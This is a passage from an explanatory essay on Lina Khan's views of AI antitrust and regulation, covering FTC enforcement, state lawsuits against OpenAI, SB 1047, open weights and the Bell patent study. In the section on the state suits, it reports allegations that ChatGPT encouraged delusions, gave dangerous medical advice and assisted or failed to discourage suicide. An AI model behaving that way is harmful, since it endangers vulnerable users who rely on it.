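Those investigations need someone willing to run them, and Khan doubted that the FTC would act independently of President Trump, who had dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson says he will use the agency's existing powers against AI fraud and deceptive claims about AI, but told lawmakers that it should not become an overarching regulator of the technology. His FTC has opened inquiries too, including one into companion chatbots in September 2025, which Wright mistakenly credits to Khan's tenure although she had left eight months earlier. The FTC still has the powers Khan describes, but their use now depends on people whose judgement she distrusts.

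The president can also undo a federal prosecution. In November 2026 Trump said a pardon for Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was "always an option", according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). He cannot pardon state crimes, which makes state prosecutors more important. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University who once worked for New York's attorney general, points out that prosecutors don't wait for all the evidence before they investigate. She told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, that the most powerful tool was dissolving corporations that repeatedly break the law.

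### The states sue OpenAI

Khan told Krugman in July that it was "incredibly important" for cities and states to fill the gap in federal enforcement. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

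These suits are a good test of Khan's position. Courts have long heard claims that a company called its product safe when it wasn't, but judges will now have to decide how such claims apply to a chatbot whose answers differ from one conversation to the next. The states may struggle to prove that a conversation caused a death, or that OpenAI's statements about safety were definite enough to be false. If they win, other developers will have a strong reason to test their products and to be careful about what they promise. A victory would still be little evidence that the law could prevent a catastrophe, since these cases concern people who have already been harmed.

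Congress could also limit enforcement of existing law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout writes that AI companies want a federal moratorium on state enforcement, immunity from collusion laws, and a regulator that deals only with AI. A broad enough moratorium would create the AI exemption that Khan says does not exist.

### The case for a new agency

Some people who share Khan's concern about concentrated power think old laws are not enough. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart borrow the idea of "technical debt" from software. Programmers build up this debt when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline, and each new feature becomes harder to add until they stop and rebuild. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the government has built up a similar debt by applying laws written for other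 industries and purposes. Congress never set suitable rules for data brokers, cloud computing or app stores, and AI companies now depend on all of them. A law aimed only at a few leading AI developers would leave those problems in place.

They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They are right about testing. Existing law can punish a developer for false claims or careless conduct, but it doesn't clearly require every developer of a powerful model to run certain tests and report the results before release. A judge deciding one case years later is also poorly equipped to design such tests.

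Teachout's objection to a special AI regulator is fair, because an agency that oversees one industry may grow close to it. The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would have a wider remit, which might make it harder for any one group of companies to dominate. They also reject the version that several industry leaders prefer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency supervises it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed even that, reportedly telling Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A new agency would not solve the problem of political will, though, because a president who can direct the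 FTC would probably try to direct the new agency too.

### "Congress needs to legislate"

Khan does not think existing law is enough. In February 2024, according to Axios (2024), she told an audience that lawmakers had tools "beyond just antitrust and competition", including structural separation, which means making a company keep certain businesses apart. On 4 October 2026 she said more directly that "Congress needs to legislate." She said the country had a long history of governing transformative but "extremely dangerous" technologies, such as railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

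This is compatible with her September post, in which she warned against neglecting existing law while debating new rules. Wright goes further by suggesting that existing law "will work just fine". Officials can investigate last month's attack under current law while Congress writes rules for future models.

Her examples are still surprising from someone who worries that large companies will get rules that favour them. A drug company needs federal approval before selling a new medicine, and a power company needs a federal licence to build and run a reactor. Both industries face safety checks in advance, as Altman proposed for AI in 2023, and both are expensive for newcomers to enter. Khan did not say she wanted the same for AI, and may have meant only that Congress had acted before.

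Railways are the more awkward example, because the agency that regulated them became a standard American case of regulatory capture. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to protect farmers and other shippers from the railways' power. From 1935 the commission also decided which trucking companies could enter the business, so it could shield the railways from a cheaper competitor. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the commission had come to depend on the railways for support and to serve their interests.

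## How does Khan think competition policy can keep AI development open?

Khan thinks parts of the AI industry may need a rule similar to common carriage, which requires a company that owns something everyone needs to serve all customers on equal terms. This principle was behind the rules of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had as one of its first jobs to stop railways from giving favoured customers cheaper freight.

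### How control spreads through the AI stack

The AI stack, or supply chain, consists of chips, cloud companies that rent out computing power, models, and the applications built on them. Khan told Krugman that one company can easily come to dominate a layer, partly through network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. If that company also sells products in a neighbouring layer, it can use its control of the first layer to win the second.

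A cloud company that rents chips to a startup and also sells its own AI model could charge the startup more, make it wait for the newest chips, or study its traffic to plan a competing product. The startup could then lose even if its model was better. Something similar can happen in distribution, because most people use AI through software that Microsoft, Apple or Google already controls. Khan said Google had used its Chrome browser and search engine to promote its own AI services.

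She also sees a conflict of interest for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power and so may not want AI models to need less of it. This argument is weaker, because a cloud company also pays for the computing power its own models use, and cheaper models may attract so many users that total demand rises.

Khan said in February 2024 that she aimed to tackle monopoly "before it becomes fully fledged", according to Axios. She thinks officials were wrong to hold back in the early 2000s, when they expected fast-moving digital markets to correct themselves.

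### Equal access, separation and merger control

An equal-access rule would make a cloud company offer rival developers the same chips, at the same prices, as its own AI teams. A regulator would have to decide what "equal" means when chips are scarce or when a large customer asks for a bulk discount. Those decisions would be worth a lot of money, so the regulator would face the kind of lobbying Khan fears.

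Limits on vertical integration, meaning ownership of several layers by one company, would remove the motive, since a cloud company without its own model has no reason to hold back somebody else's. Khan accepts that integration can have benefits and objects mainly when the owner of a bottleneck also competes in a layer that could otherwise stay competitive. A ban might lose some of these benefits. Google, for example, designs chips, runs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them, and separate companies might not coordinate that work as well.

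As FTC chair, Khan did not commit to either remedy. In March 2024 she was still asking whether antitrust law would be enough for AI or whether the government needed tools from "infrastructure markets", according to the law firm Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan*.

The FTC could already challenge mergers. It sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors relied on, and the companies dropped the deal in 2022. Khan pointed out in a February 2024 speech, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, that both companies had prospered since. But she told Krugman that the FTC later heard complaints about Nvidia as a gatekeeper. Blocking a merger can stop a company from buying control of another layer, but it doesn't address dominance the company builds itself.

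In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue and varying degrees of influence over decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to change cloud provider, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or fully analyse the effect on competition. Ferguson voted to publish the report but dissented from its warnings, which he called speculation in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*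 (2025).

### Why Khan likes open weights

Open-weights models let startups avoid some of these bottlenecks. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech at Y Combinator on 25 July 2024, Khan said they let startups spend money on products instead of training a model. A startup that builds on a closed model depends on the owner, who can suddenly raise the price. If the weights are public, the startup can keep its own copy and choose who hosts it.

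It still needs computing power, especially to train its own model. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency called the effect of open weights on competition uncertain.

Khan cautioned that a company may publish a model to attract developers, then close it once they depend on it. She compared this with Facebook, which the FTC had accused of welcoming outside apps and later restricting those that challenged it. Users would keep the copies they had, but the company could withhold the next version, and AI models go out of date quickly.

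Her second caution was that licence terms can stop users from competing. For example, Meta's terms for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Finally, criminals can use open models, and Khan mentioned voice-cloning fraud and sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. She did not discuss the pathogens or large cyberattacks that worry supporters of licensing.

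The FTC no longer promotes these views. After Khan left, it removed a staff blog post on open-weights models, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*.

### Licensing, open weights and SB 1047

A licensing rule heavily burdens open-weight developers if it holds them responsible for what other people do with their models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who runs it or stop users from training it further to remove its safeguards. The developer would have to show before release that no one could use the model to cause serious harm, and the only safe way to comply might be not to publish the weights.

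California nearly adopted a rule of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill required no permission before release, although TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), a comment from a think tank that opposed it, said that it would license open-weights models. It would have made developers test their largest models and give "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. This duty extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

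The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Meta's largest model at the time had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so Meta could have kept publishing it, but perhaps not its successor. The threshold would have become less useful over time. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026).

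Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, told Understanding AI that any release the bill stopped should have been stopped. He is right about a model that could help start a pandemic. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* proposed holding developers responsible only for known harms that come from the model itself, and addressing other harms by regulating whoever puts the model to use. That would work better for a voice-cloning scam, where the police can look for the scammer and the damage is limited.

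Khan does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, spoke at the same event as Khan, and Y Combinator, which hosted it, had organised an open letter against the bill, as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports. But Khan's speech mentioned neither the bill nor licensing. Her praise for open weights doesn't show that she opposed the bill, since in February 2025 she called efforts to require "adequate testing" before release "sensible".

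The opposition to SB 1047 also complicates the idea that incumbents want regulation because it hurts their rivals. Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders opposed the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024). OpenAI, which had asked Congress for licensing a year earlier, also opposed it, saying such rules should be federal. Meta's opposition is unsurprising because it published the leading open model. But Google and OpenAI relied mainly on closed models and might have gained from a rule that held open ones back. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

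### Boeing and the national champion

A national champion is a company that a government shields from competition or law enforcement because it seems strategically important. Khan says American technology companies have asked for this treatment for years, arguing that the country must stay ahead of China. Her main cautionary case is Boeing, which bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners, in 1997. In March 2024 she called Boeing the "single best example" of how such a strategy can be catastrophic, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’* (2024). She blames the merger for damaging Boeing's engineering culture and partly for its later safety failures.

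ITIF's *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as National Champion* (2024), from a think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects that the world market has traditionally supported only two makers of large airliners. Boeing also still had a strong competitor in Europe's Airbus. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had contributed to the plane's problems. The case is better evidence for Khan's worry about capture than for her argument about competition, because the aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification.

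### What happened when Bell gave away its patents

Khan's favourite example of successful enforcement is AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of America's telephone service and made its own equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the two businesses. The Defense Department lobbied for Bell, calling it vital to national security, so Bell was a national champion too. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell kept both businesses but had to license its existing patents for free to nearly anyone and stay out of other industries.

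Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what inventors did with the 7,820 patents. Inventors have to cite earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The four economists compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, field and number of earlier citations. Until 1954, the two groups received almost the same number of citations each year.

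Other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more often than the comparison predicted from 1955, when companies could see the settlement coming, to 1960. Citations rose by 32% among young, small companies and individual inventors, but by only about 6% among everyone else. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more, so growing interest in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain the increase.

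The economists found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open up. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anybody else's telephones. A rival could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2020 published version.

A settlement in 1982 broke up Bell, and telecommunications patents rose by 19% between 1981 and 1990, according to a study that Bove (2023) cites in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*. Khan did not mention this when she cited research on the earlier decree in February 2024, but it supports her case for limits on vertical integration. New technology was also changing the industry in those years, so the breakup may not explain the whole increase.

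For AI, the Bell study suggests that open weights will help startups most in markets that the large technology companies don't control. A free model is more valuable to a company that sells software to hospitals than to one whose product must compete with Google's inside Google's browser. Forcing AI developers to give models away could also do more damage than the decree did. Regulators allowed Bell a steady return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. An AI developer has no such guarantee and might not pay to train the next model.

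### DeepSeek and the argument over when to act

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weights model that competed with the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025), a *New York Times* essay, Khan called DeepSeek a "canary in the coal mine" and argued that American companies had grown complacent because they faced too little competition at home. As further evidence, she noted that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google made little use of it until some of them had left for smaller companies.

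Mark Jamison, in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025), concluded the opposite, that a newcomer had overcome barriers Khan's side considered insurmountable. His argument is stronger when it comes to models, because DeepSeek competed without the leaders' money or unrestricted access to the best chips. But one Chinese company's success doesn't show that an American startup can get fair terms from a cloud company or reach customers through a rival's software.

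Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican FTC commissioner, disagreed with Khan mainly about timing. Her *Antitrust and AI* (June 2025) described fierce competition among at least seven developers. She expected the market to consolidate eventually, since models are expensive to build and improve with scale, and she shared Khan's worry about companies that start out open and later close off access. But she thought it was "great" if a company won by making a better product, and she did not want officials to write rules in advance about how many competitors there should be or what they should charge.

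Holyoak's approach avoids breaking up a company that is large because it is efficient, but court cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, which supports Holyoak's position. But he also banned exclusive distribution deals for Gemini so that Google could not carry its dominance into AI in the same way, which is the danger Khan describes.

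### Can AI be both competitive and safe?

More competition could make AI more dangerous. An agreement to slow down is harder to reach among ten developers than among three, and equal access to chips would help more developers compete. Khan answers with her untested *Keppel* argument that the FTC could forbid a reckless practice for every company at once. Competition improves safety mainly when customers bear the harm, as when a bank avoids an AI agent that loses its money.

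If most of the economy relied on one AI model, a single flaw could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Khan made the general point in March 2024, warning that one shock to a concentrated system can have "cascading effects", according to Mintz.

The conflict is sharper with open weights. Anthropic could withdraw its two models when the Commerce Department intervened in June 2026, but the department's order would have achieved very little if the company had already published the weights.

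Most of Khan's proposals do not involve publishing weights, so they are compatible with strict safety rules. A government could make cloud companies serve every developer on equal terms and also require each developer to test its models. Testers of an open-weights model would have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards, and a very capable model might fail for that reason alone. Khan does not say in her 2024 speech or 2025 essay what should happen in that case.

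### How her forecast looks in late 2026

In May 2023 Khan warned that a few powerful companies controlled the raw materials of AI and could come to dominate it. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are newcomers that have overtaken Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which fits Khan's view that breakthroughs come from outsiders but fits less well with her fear that incumbents would shut them out. Yet both newcomers relied on money and computing power from the big cloud companies, so incumbents still had a large influence on who could compete at the top.

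Startups also have more open models to choose from. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Ergo suits startups that don't need the best model. It also suits Amazon, because customers may rent Amazon's computers to run it. Khan's first caution applies if Amazon later stops publishing weights.

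The best open-weights models, however, are Chinese. They trail the leading closed models by some months and may also depend on them. American officials accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, November 2026). If the official is right, DeepSeek and its successors are weaker evidence than Khan thought that a developer can do without the leaders' level of spending.
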